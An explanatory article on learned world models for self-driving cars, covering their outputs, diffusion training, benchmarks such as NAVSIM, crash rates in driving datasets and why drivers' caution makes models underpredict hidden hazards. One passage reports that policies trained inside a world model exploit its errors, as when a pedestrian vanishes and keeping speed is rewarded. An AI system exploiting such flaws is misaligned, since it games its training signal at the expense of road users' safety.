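# Learned world models in self-driving and the hazards missing from driving data

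## What a driving world model is and what it is used for

A driving world model is a learned program that predicts how a traffic scene will unfold. It takes recent sensor data from a car and, usually, a path the car might take next, and it produces one possible continuation of the scene, often as camera video. Carmakers and research groups use these models to choose manoeuvres on the road, to train driving software and to test it before release. The models learn mostly from driving logs, which are recordings of sensor data and vehicle motion from real drives. Nearly all of those drives ended safely, so a model may predict a safe ending where a crash would actually follow.

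The ego vehicle is the car that carries the sensors and whose next move is being planned. Its policy is the part of the driving system that turns observations into a planned trajectory.

### A distribution over futures

Written as a formula, a world model is a conditional probability distribution:

p(future | past, trajectory)

The future is the scene over the next few seconds, in whatever form the model outputs it. The past is what the sensors have recorded up to now, from a single image to a longer history of frames. The trajectory is a proposed series of positions and headings for the ego vehicle over those same few seconds, so an engineer can keep the past fixed and try several trajectories. The bar means "given", and p assigns a probability to each possible future. Generative models draw samples from this distribution, called rollouts, rather than outputting the distribution itself.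 To estimate an event's probability under the model, one draws many rollouts and calculates the share that contain it.

Some models condition on more variables. *X-World 1.6* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, defines its model as a distribution over video given a scene, a set of controls and the camera positions. The controls include the motion of the other road users, so whoever sets up the scenario decides what the other cars do, and the model generates the video. Such a model gives no probability that another driver will pull out, so that probability has to come from the person or program that wrote the scenario.

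Suppose the ego vehicle is about to pass a van stopped at the side of a street. A second car, hidden behind the van from all the ego vehicle's cameras, may pull out just as the ego vehicle comes level. In another version of the scene, a car approaches the stopped van, or the ego vehicle itself when stopped, from behind, and its driver may fail to brake. Does the model's probability for each outcome match how often that outcome follows, in real traffic, from scenes that look the same to the sensors when the ego vehicle drives the proposed trajectory?

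Suppose a car pulls out once in 500 such passes. A model that never produces the second car is right 499 times out of 500 and scores very well on any ordinary measure of accuracy. But a fleet that makes 10,000 such passes meets the car about 20 times. Even a model that gave the car exactly the right probability would leave it out of every rollout in a batch of 100 about 82 per cent of the time.

### What the models output

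Camera video is the most direct form, because a policy that reads camera images can take generated ones in place of real ones. XPeng's model produces seven synchronized views. The phone and car maker Xiaomi reports seven-view videos of up to 45 seconds in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), and Waymo generates lidar data as well as video. Generating video takes a lot of computation, and the models are poor at keeping track of things out of sight. XPeng's engineers say their rollouts can run past 30 seconds, but after a long occlusion the model may fail to restore what was there before. A car that drove behind the van some time ago could be missing when that area comes back into view.

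An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into small cubes and marks each as free or filled, often with the kind of object that fills it. The model that Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025) use in *AD-R1* takes past observations and a candidate trajectory and returns a sequence of these grids. A program can then check the geometry for collisions without interpreting an image. Some occupancy models compress the grid into discrete tokens and predict the next ones much as a language model predicts words, while others use diffusion, the method behind most video generators. *GenieDrive* (2025) describes both approaches and uses its own occupancy forecast to guide video generation. The drawback is that the grids used for training depend on costly 3D annotation, as the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes.

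A compact latent state is a block of numbers that summarises the scene and that nobody can view directly. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computes the future state by adding to the present state an increment that depends on the candidate trajectory. The whole system has 27 million parameters and processes 132 frames a second on one consumer graphics card. The trade-off for this speed is that the network returns only one state for each candidate, so it cannot represent, for example, a 1-in-500 chance of a car. Its training loss pulls that state towards the typical outcome.

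The simplest models predict only the paths of other road users. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) describes one called GenAD, which places the ego vehicle and the surrounding vehicles in one shared latent space and samples joint futures for all of them. Models of this kind can represent several different outcomes with little computation. But they predict paths only for vehicles on their list, so a car that no sensor has detected is left out unless the designers add an entry for it.

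### What the training objective rewards

A video diffusion model learns by repairing spoiled recordings. The procedure in *X-World 1.6* is typical. A network that engineers have trained beforehand compresses the recorded video clip into a smaller array of numbers, x₀. The training program draws random noise ε of the same size and mixes the two:

x_σ = (1 − σ) x₀ + σ ε

where σ, between 0 and 1, sets how much noise goes in. The model v receives the mixture, the noise level and the conditions c (the ego trajectory, images of the scene, any other controls), and has to output the difference between noise and clean video. The loss is the average squared error, with a weight w for each noise level:

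L = E[ w(σ) ‖ v(x_σ, σ; c) − (ε − x₀) ‖² ]

The program repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce this error across the training clips. To generate a new video, it starts from pure noise and uses the model's output to remove the noise step by step.

The only correct answer in that loss is x₀, the future that was recorded. For any noisy input, the answer with the smallest expected error is the average over all the clips that could have produced it, and a model that had learned these averages perfectly would generate futures in the same proportions as the data. If the logs hold a thousand passes of a stopped van and no car ever comes out from behind it, every one of those clips trains the model to predict an empty road. The loss has no term for safety or for what would have happened if the driver had passed faster or closer. It also weights all parts of the picture equally, so background and general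 appearance dominate it, as *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out.

XPeng's engineers built about a million training examples to teach the model to redraw a street from new angles. In each example, the reference images of the surroundings come from a different camera path, but the target is still the real video and the trajectory is still the one the car drove. Later fine-tuning rewards picture quality and how closely the video follows the commanded motion. Jia and colleagues likewise check the predicted future state only for the logged action. The other candidate actions have a simulator score but no observed future to compare with.

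Developers can change the data. Xiaomi's team found that natural video contains few collisions, so it added crashes from simulators and video generators. Its published examples include a car that approaches the vehicle ahead and hits it, which is close to the second version of the van scene. The example shows that the model can depict such a crash, but a selected clip can't show how often one would occur across many rollouts of an ordinary approach.

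### Three uses, and what an error does in each

In a moving car, a world model helps choose among candidate trajectories. The policy proposes several, the model predicts what follows each one, a scoring function rates the predictions, and the car follows the trajectory with the highest rating. Jia and colleagues do this with a small set of candidates and limit how much the predicted future can change each score. Suppose one candidate passes the van at full speed and another slows down. If neither predicted future contains the second car, the fast candidate scores higher because it makes more progress, and the car immediately follows it on a real road. Even correct predictions have limits here, because selection cannot produce a good trajectory that the policy never proposed, as Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*.

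Training a policy inside the model takes longer. The policy tries trajectories, the model predicts their consequences, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the ones that earn high reward more likely. Zeng and Dong cite Think2Drive, which runs many such rollouts in parallel in a latent space, and Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, report that a policy trained partly this way now drives customers' cars. The model's errors during training affect the policy's parameters, so their effects remain when the world model is no longer running. Training also tends to exploit such errors. Yan and colleagues describe models that, given a trajectory aimed at a pedestrian, make the pedestrian disappear, which would reward a policy for keeping its speed.

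In testing, the world model replaces the road, and the policy under test does not change. A missing hazard therefore doesn't affect how the car drives, but it falsely reassures the people who decide whether to release it. An invented hazard wastes their time, whereas in the other two uses it makes the car brake unnecessarily. Some evidence suggests that these tests track reality. Xiaomi's team tested six versions of its policy and found that the ranking matched the one from real-vehicle tests on two faults, hazardous lane changes (correlation −0.88) and late braking (−0.84). The correlations are presumably negative because one test counts faults and the other awards a score. XPeng's reviewers judged that version 1.6 of its world model reproduced known failures more faithfully than version 1.0 in 19 per cent of cases and less faithfully in 3.6 per cent, but there is no figure for how often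 it reproduced them at all. Both results concern faults that the engineers already knew to look for, so they have little bearing on hazards that the simulator never generates.

### Open loop, closed loop and the PDMS

In an open-loop test, the policy receives recorded data, and its output does not affect what comes next. Older versions measured the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, which proved a poor guide to driving ability. *NAVSIM* (2024) recounts that about 75 per cent of the scenes in nuScenes, a widely used dataset, involve driving straight, and that a small network with no sensor view of the road matched the best systems.

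NAVSIM, the benchmark which that paper introduced, replaces distance with consequences. The policy sees one real moment and commits to a trajectory for four seconds. A simulator moves the ego vehicle along it while the other road users repeat their recorded motion, whatever the ego vehicle does. The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

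NC stands for "no collision". It is 0 for an at-fault collision with a road user, 0.5 for hitting a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC, drivable area compliance, is 0 if the car leaves the road. EP is progress along the route, relative to a safe upper bound that a rule-based planner finds. TTC, time to collision, is 1 unless at some point the car would soon crash if it kept its current course. C measures comfort. NAVSIM computes the score for each scene and averages the results. Human drivers score 94.8 out of 100, the system of Jia and colleagues scores 92.2, and a car that holds its speed and heading scores 20.6.

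In the van example, the second car stays where it is in the test because it did so in the recording. If both passes are smooth and free of contact, with an EP of 1 for the fast one and 0.6 for the careful one, the fast pass scores 1.00 and the careful pass 0.83. The benchmark also leaves out scenes in which the human driver's trajectory scores below 0.8, to remove faulty annotations and tasks without an acceptable solution. This rule excludes any scene in which the recorded driver caused a crash. If the car that fails to brake hits the ego vehicle from behind, NAVSIM does not count the collision as at-fault.

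In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested whether a policy needs to see current traffic to get a high PDMS. They removed its cameras and gave it information stored from earlier drives past the same spot, along with its current speed, acceleration and navigation command. It scored 91.1, against 93.7 with cameras. The starting speed and acceleration often show that the recorded driver was already braking, and continuing cautiously for four seconds is usually enough for a high score. A difference of a point or two in PDMS is therefore weak evidence that a planner handles other road users better. A second version of NAVSIM adds a stage with synthetic views and reactive traffic, and *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that this version's results correlate strongly with closed-loop scores. Even there, the policy scored 45.0 without cameras, against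 46.7 with them.

In a closed-loop test, the policy acts, the simulator updates the scene in response and produces new observations, and the policy acts again, so small errors can accumulate and other road users can respond. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in a conventional simulator, the policy completed 30.5 per cent of routes successfully with cameras and 9.5 per cent without them.

A world model can replace the simulator in this loop, and *ZYT-World* (2026) presents it as an affordable alternative to road tests, where dangerous events are rare. In *HelloWorld* (2026), a driving model called Alpamayo 1.5 plans a path from generated images, and the world model generates the next images along that path. After a few rounds, both models are handling situations that the log doesn't contain, and the world model is continuing from its own earlier output. No recording then determines what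 the other cars do. If the second car doesn't come out from behind the van in any rollout, a policy that always passes at full speed will finish the test without a collision.

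## What driving logs contain and what they leave out

The model's training logs largely determine whether the second car ever comes out from behind the van in a rollout. An event can be missing from those logs for four reasons. It may be too rare to have occurred in the hours recorded so far. Drivers may have noticed the danger and prevented the crash. The event may follow only from an action that no driver took, such as driving on towards a pedestrian. Or it may be a reaction to a self-driving car, which logs of human drivers can't show. Recording more of the same kind of driving slowly fixes the first problem but does much less about the other three.

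### Rare events

Official crash rates give a rough idea of how many crashes a dataset should contain. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road safety agency, counts 6,180,241 police-reported crashes over 3.29 trillion vehicle miles, or 1.9 per million miles. Many crashes involve two or more vehicles, so the rate for any one car is higher. The National Safety Council, or NSC, gives 10,945,000 as the number of vehicles in those crashes, which works out at 3.3 per million miles. At an assumed average speed of 30 miles an hour, 1,000 hours of driving cover 30,000 miles:

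30,000 miles × 3.3 crashes per million miles ≈ 0.1 crashes

That is about one crash in 10,000 hours. Including NSC's estimate of crashes not reported to the police raises the rate to about one in 5,000 hours.

*CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) lists the sizes of the main public datasets. The private ones are larger. NVIDIA collected about 3.1 million 20-second clips for its own world models, according to *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), and the production planner in *World Engine* (2026) was trained on more than 80,000 hours of logs.

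| Dataset | Where the driving took place | Hours | Police-reported crashes expected at the US average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 5.6 | 0.0006 |
| nuPlan | Three US cities and Singapore | 1,200 | 0.12 |
| NVIDIA's PhysicalAI driving set | 25 countries | about 1,700 | 0.17 |
| OpenDV | At least 40 countries, mostly YouTube videos | 2,059 | 0.2 |
| NVIDIA's private world-model set | Not stated | about 17,000 | 1.7 |
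| *World Engine* production logs | Not stated | over 80,000 | 8 |

These estimates are rough, because much of the driving took place outside the US and professional data-collection drivers probably crash less than the average motorist, but they show the order of magnitude. If each crash, including the approach to it, lasts five seconds, the 80,000 hours contain about 40 seconds of crash data. Companies with their own fleets also train on the public datasets. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* lists PhysicalAI, nuPlan and nuScenes among its training data, along with recordings from Xiaomi's own cars.

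The available evidence on crashes in these datasets agrees with the arithmetic. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* describes nuScenes, OpenDV and NAVSIM as almost entirely free of collisions. The available labels for PhysicalAI measure how eventful a clip is, which is a much weaker criterion than whether it contains a collision. *DriveWAM* (2026) treats a tag as rare if it appears in fewer than 1 per cent of test clips, but something that appears in 1 per cent of 20-second clips occurs about once in half an hour of driving. For NVIDIA's *CASCADE*, a set of detailed annotations for PhysicalAI, a classifier labelled about 30,000 of some 300,000 clips "non-nominal". The stated reasons for including a clip are that the ego vehicle or another road user adapted to something, or that the surroundings were unusual, and a construction zone is enough to qualify.

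If an event never appears in a dataset, how common could it still be? Suppose it has probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A thousand passes of a stopped van with no second car are therefore compatible with a second car appearing on as many as 1 pass in 333. In the running example the true rate is 1 in 500, and at that rate a thousand passes would include no second car about 13.5 per cent of the time. Likewise, 1,000 hours without a crash only show that the crash rate is below 3 per 1,000 hours, a limit thirty times the US average.

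The bound is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so more data fixes this kind of absence, but the amount needed is large. Ruling out a rate of one event per million miles takes three million miles without the event.

### Conflicts that drivers resolved

A driver about to pass the van may glimpse the second car's bumper and brake, so the log contains that car and a safe outcome. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* attributes the shortage of collisions partly to the drivers and safety operators who record the data, because they resolve most conflicts before contact. A safety operator sits in a test car to take over when its software errs.

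More logs from the same drivers add crashes and averted crashes in the same proportion as before. If drivers avoid a crash in 99 conflicts out of 100, ten times as much data still contains 99 averted crashes for every crash. That proportion is correct for those drivers but provides little evidence about a car that keeps its speed. The logged crashes, at least the severe ones, also differ from those an alert planner at a legal speed would have. NHTSA reports that 30 per cent of US road deaths in 2024 occurred in crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver, and that 19 per cent of all drivers in fatal crashes were speeding.

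Curators can also remove crashes on purpose. Alam and colleagues excluded crashes and their aftermath from their own dataset, which contains 36,204 hours of dashcam video from YouTube. They wanted a record of ordinary traffic, and the dashcam clips people share contain far more collisions and near misses than ordinary traffic does.

Other researchers collect the kind of data that Alam and colleagues discarded. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* uses 6,194 crash clips for training, taken from MM-AU, a dataset of accident videos filmed from inside cars. An average US car would have to drive about 1.9 billion miles to get into that many police-reported crashes. Developers can't use such a collection to work out how often similar situations end in a crash, because every video was included for its accident and nobody collected the similar approaches that ended safely. The researchers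 also had to estimate the filming car's path from the video, whereas the logs of a sensor-equipped car record it directly.

### Actions nobody took

The bound of 3/n applies only to trials like the ones in the log. Suppose the driver slowed down in 950 of the thousand passes and kept going at full speed in the other 50. For a full-speed pass, n is 50, so the upper bound on the probability of the second car is about 6 per cent. If the log contained no full-speed passes, it would give no bound for them, however many slower passes it contained.

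Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *ReSim*, attribute a common failure of driving world models to this gap. The models have seen hardly any examples of a car leaving the road or steering into an obstacle, so when given such a trajectory they tend to generate a safe but incorrect outcome. Professional drivers will not supply such dangerous examples, so the team used a conventional simulator in which one of the driving programs chose its steering and speed at random. They added 88,000 simulated clips to 85,000 from NAVSIM and 4 million from OpenDV. They then tested the model on Waymo recordings, which were not in its training data, and measured how far the motion in the generated video departed from the commanded path. The error was 0.86 with the simulated clips and 1.18 without them. Because that test used real drivers' paths, it shows that the video follows commands better in ordinary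 driving. For dangerous paths, the team relied on human raters, who preferred ReSim's videos for realism and for following the trajectory. Neither test compared predicted crashes with real ones.

Recording a wider range of drivers helps to some extent. In a talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, says that the driving in a simulator's training data does not have to be good and that "any kind of driving" will do. Millions of customers make more kinds of mistakes than a few hundred professionals. But drivers who have seen a pedestrian almost never keep driving at them. Recordings of cars that kept going presumably come mostly from drivers who saw the pedestrian late or not at all, whereas a planner has to compare its options in scenes where it has detected the pedestrian in time.

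### Reactions to a robot car

Other drivers respond to the ego vehicle, and they may respond differently when a computer is driving it. In *Why world models must do more than simulate*, Lou Tiancheng, the founder and chief technology officer of the self-driving company Pony.ai, gives the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic. An oncoming driver may slow down or speed up, partly because of how the turning car begins to move. Lou argues that human driving data can teach a model how people respond to other people, but that once a robot car behaves differently, even if it behaves better, developers have to observe the responses rather than assume them. Although this argument suits Pony.ai, which has such cars on the road, it is hard to fault.

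A robot car might stop behind a stopped van and wait where most people would steer around it. The driver behind, who can see no reason for the robot car to stop, may fail to brake in time more often than human logs suggest. More data from human driving would not reveal this. Logs from robot cars would, but they record reactions to the policy that was driving at the time, and people may react differently to a later version that waits longer or pulls out sooner.

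### What a very large fleet adds

Most of the datasets above are tiny compared with what the biggest fleets drive. Tesla counts over three million of its vehicles in the US, whose owners drive them manually for more than 30 billion miles a year. At this scale, an event that happens once in a million miles happens 30,000 times a year. If these cars crash at the average rate, they are in about 100,000 police-reported crashes a year, sixteen times the number of crash clips that the researchers took from MM-AU. Tesla evidently records many of these crashes. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports Tesla's count of 830 major collisions over roughly 4.4 billion miles with FSD (Supervised), the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. According to Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*, a formula based on over 22 billion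 miles of fleet data predicts a driver's collision rate from habits such as hard braking and following too closely.

Elluswamy describes several ways to pick out the useful moments without anyone watching all of the data: explicit triggers, small neural networks that detect particular scenarios, and continuous comparison of the model's predictions with what then happened. The comparison is the most promising way to find missing hazards, because it can catch surprises that no engineer thought to define. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an AI "Critic" that examines the millions of miles the company's cars drive each week and flags their undesirable behaviour.

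Much of Lou's objection also doesn't apply to Waymo's miles, because people in the surrounding traffic are reacting to a robot car. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports the company's estimate that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have been. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the reduction at 82%, and the two figures together imply that about 185 injury crashes did happen. A general shortage of dangerous moments is therefore no longer a convincing complaint about these companies' data.

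A safe fleet still produces few crashes to learn from. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. A human supervises Tesla's FSD and takes over when a conflict develops, so many of those conflicts also end safely in the log.

Each crash also shows the result of only one action. With billions of miles of data, engineers can look for nearly identical situations in which one driver slowed and another did not. But drivers usually slow for a reason, perhaps one that the cameras missed, and more data does not remove this difference between the drivers who slowed and those who did not. Tesla's formula predicts a higher collision rate as hard braking increases, although hard braking often prevents collisions.

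A trigger also needs something in the data to set it off. If the hidden driver behind the van is about to pull out but notices the ego vehicle and stays put, the ego vehicle's rear cameras may record a car at the kerb a second later. Nobody braked and no prediction failed, so the near miss will look like an uneventful street in the archive, if the car saves the footage at all.

Selecting data by triggers also changes how often events appear in it. *DriveWAM* keeps every PhysicalAI clip above a certain interest score and half of the others. In the van example, a rule like this would turn 1 car in 500 passes into about 1 in 250, and a model that reproduced its training data would predict the car twice as often as it really appears. Engineers can correct for this if they record what they discard. Correcting is harder for a dataset like NVIDIA's private one, which its builders sampled to match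 a target mix of driving conditions.

Outside researchers can check little of this because the companies keep most of the recordings. Official databases are no substitute. The US register of fatal crashes codes more than 170 items per crash, as Alam and colleagues note, but it is a table with no video of the seconds before impact. Lou, who has access to a fleet, adds that some new miles are more informative than others and that the hard part is knowing which of a model's assumptions are failing. Waymo says nobody can find every edge case on the road, and it relies on closed-loop simulation to discover some of the rarest before its cars encounter them. If that simulator is itself a learned world model, it has to generate events that may be missing from its training logs.

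## How drivers' caution becomes a false prediction about the road

A world model can predict the second car far too rarely even when the logs contain it thousands of times. The argument for this has five steps:

1. Logged drivers mostly pass the van when it is safe to pass.
2. They decide with the help of cues that the model doesn't receive or doesn't use.
3. Training fits the model to what followed their actions.
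4. The model therefore treats a pass at full speed as evidence that the street was clear.
5. A planner needs to know something else, namely what would happen if the car were made to pass, whether or not a driver would have chosen to.

The result is a laundered assumption, which is a pattern in how the logged drivers behaved that the model treats as a fact about the road. Here, the assumption is that cars don't pull out in front of a vehicle that keeps its speed. Engineers can dispute the assumptions about other road users in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules, because those assumptions are written down, but a laundered assumption shows up only in the model's predictions.

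### The hidden car in numbers

Take a busier street than before, where a car pulls out from behind the van in 2 per cent of approaches, whatever the ego vehicle does. Suppose drivers usually notice some sign of it. They keep going in 95 per cent of the approaches where no car is coming and in 5 per cent of those where one is. These figures are invented, but they show how the effect works. A million approaches divide up as follows:

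| | Driver keeps going | Driver holds back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car pulls out | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |
| No car | 931,000 | 49,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 932,000 | 68,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 932,000 drivers who kept going, 1,000 met the second car, or about 0.11 per cent. A car made to keep going on every approach would meet it 20,000 times in a million, or 2 per cent, which is nearly 19 times as often. In the notation of causal inference:

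p(car | go) ≈ 0.0011

p(car | do(go)) = 0.02

Conditioning gives the share among drivers who chose to go, while intervening gives the share for a car made to go regardless of anything a driver noticed. The "do" that marks an intervention comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation.

More logs from the same drivers would leave the share at 0.11 per cent. A million approaches already fix it to within a few thousandths of a percentage point, so further data would only add precision to a figure that is wrong for the planner. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) argues that the same error in learning from demonstrations would remain even if the dataset contained every possible sequence of events, because the demonstrators acted on information that the dataset doesn't record. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende,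 Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) notes that a larger network wouldn't help either.

Drivers who held back met the second car 19,000 times in 68,000, or 28 per cent of the time, and this figure misleads in the opposite direction. A model that had learned these proportions would show the car in 28 per cent of rollouts for a cautious approach and in 0.11 per cent for a fast one, wrongly implying that slowing down makes a car more likely to emerge from behind a van. If the planner's scoring function penalises being close to other vehicles, this difference would favour keeping speed.

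### Careful drivers and careless ones

A large fleet's logs also include people who pass vans without looking. Their effect is easiest to see in odds:

odds of a car, given go = odds of a car × p(go | car) / p(go | no car)

With the figures above, this is 2/98 × 5/95, or 1 to 931. The last factor measures how much the drivers' choice depended on the second car. If drivers kept going in half of the occupied cases instead of 5 per cent, the conditional figure would rise to 1.06 per cent, still about half the true risk. The two match only if drivers keep going equally often whether or not a car is coming. Careless drivers in the logs therefore reduce the error, but almost all the data would have to come from them to eliminate it.

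The problem gets worse as the recorded drivers get better. In an example from Rezende and colleagues, an agent enters a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5 and running away gives 0, so an agent that decides to hug before seeing the bear gets 0.25 on average. An experienced agent hugs only teddies. A model that learns from this agent's records, and receives its actions but not the kind of bear, will predict a reward close to 1 for entering the forest and hugging. If staying at home gives a certain 0.6, a planner that relies on this model will choose the forest, where even an agent that can tell the bears apart gets only 0.5 on average.

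The researchers then generated 500 random policies for this problem and calculated exactly which model each policy's records would produce. Better policies produced more unrealistically optimistic models. A company that filters its logs for skilled driving may therefore get a world model that is less reliable at predicting what happens to an unskilled planner.

### Cues the model doesn't receive

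In causal terms, information that the driver used and the model lacks is a confounder, a hidden variable that influences both the action and the outcome. In the van example, it might be headlights reflected in a shop window, front wheels turning under the van, or the sound of an engine.

The best objection is that a sensor-equipped car often perceives more than its driver does. It has cameras on every side and may have a lidar on the roof, and it never looks away. If the recording includes everything that influenced the driver, then the driver's choice adds no information about the second car, and conditioning and intervening give the same answer:

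p(car | scene, go) = p(car | scene, do(go))

Ortega and colleagues derive this equality for the fully observed case and conclude that the effect is probably negligible when observations are informative enough. This seems right for much of driving. A pedestrian standing in plain view on a crossing appears in the recording, so a model that makes full use of the recording does not need to infer the pedestrian from the driver's braking. If the second car is hidden from the driver too, drivers will keep going just as often when it is there as when it is not, and the logs will show the true 2 per cent. For a decision made at a single moment, then, the problem is limited to hazards that drivers notice but that are missing from the model's inputs.

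Some hazards fall into this group. Lidar measures shapes, but it does not record sounds or what a driver knows about the street from driving there every day. The model also receives much less than the sensors record. *openpilot 0.11* describes the current world model of comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance system openpilot. A compression network reduces two camera images of 128 by 256 pixels to 16,384 numbers, a twelfth of the original amount. A driver might recognise a sliver of bumper that covers less than one pixel in such an image.

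A larger gap arises because a proposed trajectory lasts several seconds and the driver keeps watching throughout. If the second car's bumper appears after one second, the driver brakes during the next. So in almost all logged four-second trajectories at constant speed, nothing came out. Lidar doesn't help, because no sensor can record at the start what happens later. A model that receives the whole trajectory at once will therefore predict even a completely hidden car too rarely.

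The analysis by Rezende and colleagues covers models of this kind, which predict a later observation from the starting state and a list of actions, without generating what the agent saw in between. A model that generates the scene step by step can avoid the error. It predicts the next moment from the scene so far and the current action, and only then receives the next action. The command to keep going at second two arrives after the model has generated the scene with or without the bumper, so it can't influence whether the bumper appears.

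Recording the cue is also not enough if nobody ever acted against it. Write z for the cue. The standard correction, called backdoor adjustment, is:

p(car | do(go)) = Σ p(z) p(car | z, go)

The sum runs over all values of z, and it works only if drivers sometimes kept going at each value. In the table, 1,000 drivers kept going despite a car. If none had, the model would have no examples of what happens when a driver does.

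Rezende and colleagues guarantee such examples by having their agent choose an intended action and then, with a small probability, carry out a random one. The model receives the intention as an extra input, so it can separate the action's effects from the information behind the agent's choice. They also tested a version in a three-dimensional maze where food appears at random on the left or the right, giving the model the policy's action probabilities instead of the intention. The uncorrected model generated food too often, while the corrected one generated it about half the time, matching the maze.

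Human drivers have reasons for what they do near stopped vans, but logs don't record those reasons. With a driverless car, the company can store everything the policy received and give it to the world model, so no cue the policy used is hidden from the model. But software that always responds to the same scene in the same way provides no examples of other responses, and few companies would want it to try random ones on a public road.

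### What accuracy on logs rewards

A large network might do more than tabulate what followed each action. It could learn from millions of clips that drivers leave the kerb for reasons of their own, and so give the second car the same probability whether or not the ego vehicle slows. But training on driving logs would push it away from this answer. Log loss is a standard penalty for giving a low probability to what actually happened. A planner needs the forecast of 2 per cent in every case, but on the figures in the table that forecast has about twice the log loss of the best forecast that uses the driver's choice as a clue.

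*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) studied this conflict in models that predict other road users' paths from the self-driving car's planned path. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) had proposed such models to answer questions such as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Tang and colleagues simulated two cars heading for the same crossing point from 15 metres away, a robot car at 5 metres a second and a human-driven car at 8. In the data, both cars followed a standard model of human driving, so the slower one usually gave way.

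The researchers then had the robot car accelerate hard, to 10 metres a second. According to the conditional distribution, the human driver always yields and the cars never collide. When the robot car carried out the manoeuvre in the simulation, the human driver sometimes did not yield, and otherwise started braking much later than predicted. This is probably because drivers in the original traffic accelerated towards the crossing only when the other car was already giving way. The conditional distribution in effect describes a human driver who knows the robot car's plan in advance.

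They found signs of the same fault in Trajectron++, a published path predictor, on the nuScenes dataset. They divided the ego vehicle's future path into three two-second parts and measured how much each part improved predictions of where other road users would be in the first two seconds. Nobody can react to a manoeuvre that has not happened yet, so the second and third parts should contribute nothing. On one measure of accuracy, each contributed about a third as much as the first. Blocking one input channel reduced these contributions to zero, but it also cut the model's advantage in likelihood score over a model without the ego path from 13.4 per cent to 4.8 per cent. Distance errors barely changed.

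*MotionLM* (2023) contains a similar comparison on Waymo's motion data. When the researchers gave the model one vehicle's entire future path at the start, it missed the other vehicle's real path in 13.4 per cent of cases, compared with 13.8 per cent when it received the path step by step. The difference is small, but the version that is wrong for planning would still rank higher on accuracy. Neither experiment shows how many crashes the fault would cause. Tang and colleagues say this is hard to measure without running the planner, and that it is easier to prevent the leak in the design. They also call preventing the leak only a basic requirement, since a model without it can still be wrong about plans unlike any in its data.

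Another response is to change the data. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the learner act for itself, then having an expert who knows the hidden variable reveal what the right action would have been. They call the problem open when there is only a fixed set of recordings and no expert to consult, and researchers were still working on it in late 2026. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines successful demonstrations with records of a non-expert policy, which may be random, including the bad states it ended up in. The randomly driven simulator clips in *ReSim* serve much the same purpose.

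*BranchDrive* (2026) intervenes directly by running thirteen predefined policies in simulation from the same situation, so that their outcomes can be compared. This removes the link between the action and what the driver knew, but the driver's judgement still affects which situations are included. The dataset keeps only those in which an expert program made a recognisable safety manoeuvre, and *BranchDrive* warns that it may under-represent the expert's failures. For example, it might include a van scene in which the expert detected the second car and braked, but omit one in which the expert missed it.

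### When an action counts as evidence

*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes in general terms how selecting the records in which someone took a particular action also changes the mix of hidden circumstances in those records. This is why a passenger who sees a human driver keep going past the van can reasonably infer that the way is clear. The inference fails when the action comes from a planner that had no information about the second car.

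Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from the expert's games, without ever receiving the location, correctly predicts that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize. If the model then picks a box at random and processes its own pick as if the expert had made it, it predicts the prize with certainty. The true probability is one half. Treating the pick as an intervention gives the right answer, because the pick then leaves the probabilities of the two locations unchanged:

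p(location | do(pick)) = p(location)

The error can reinforce itself over many steps. The same researchers built a model of a somewhat unreliable expert playing five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. They then let the model choose machines in three runs of twenty rounds each. When it processed its own choices as evidence, it tended to repeat them, and in two of the three runs it favoured a bad machine. When it processed them as interventions, it settled mainly on the best machine in all three runs. In a driving rollout, each additional second at full speed could similarly count as more evidence that the street is clear, while the ego vehicle gets closer to the van.

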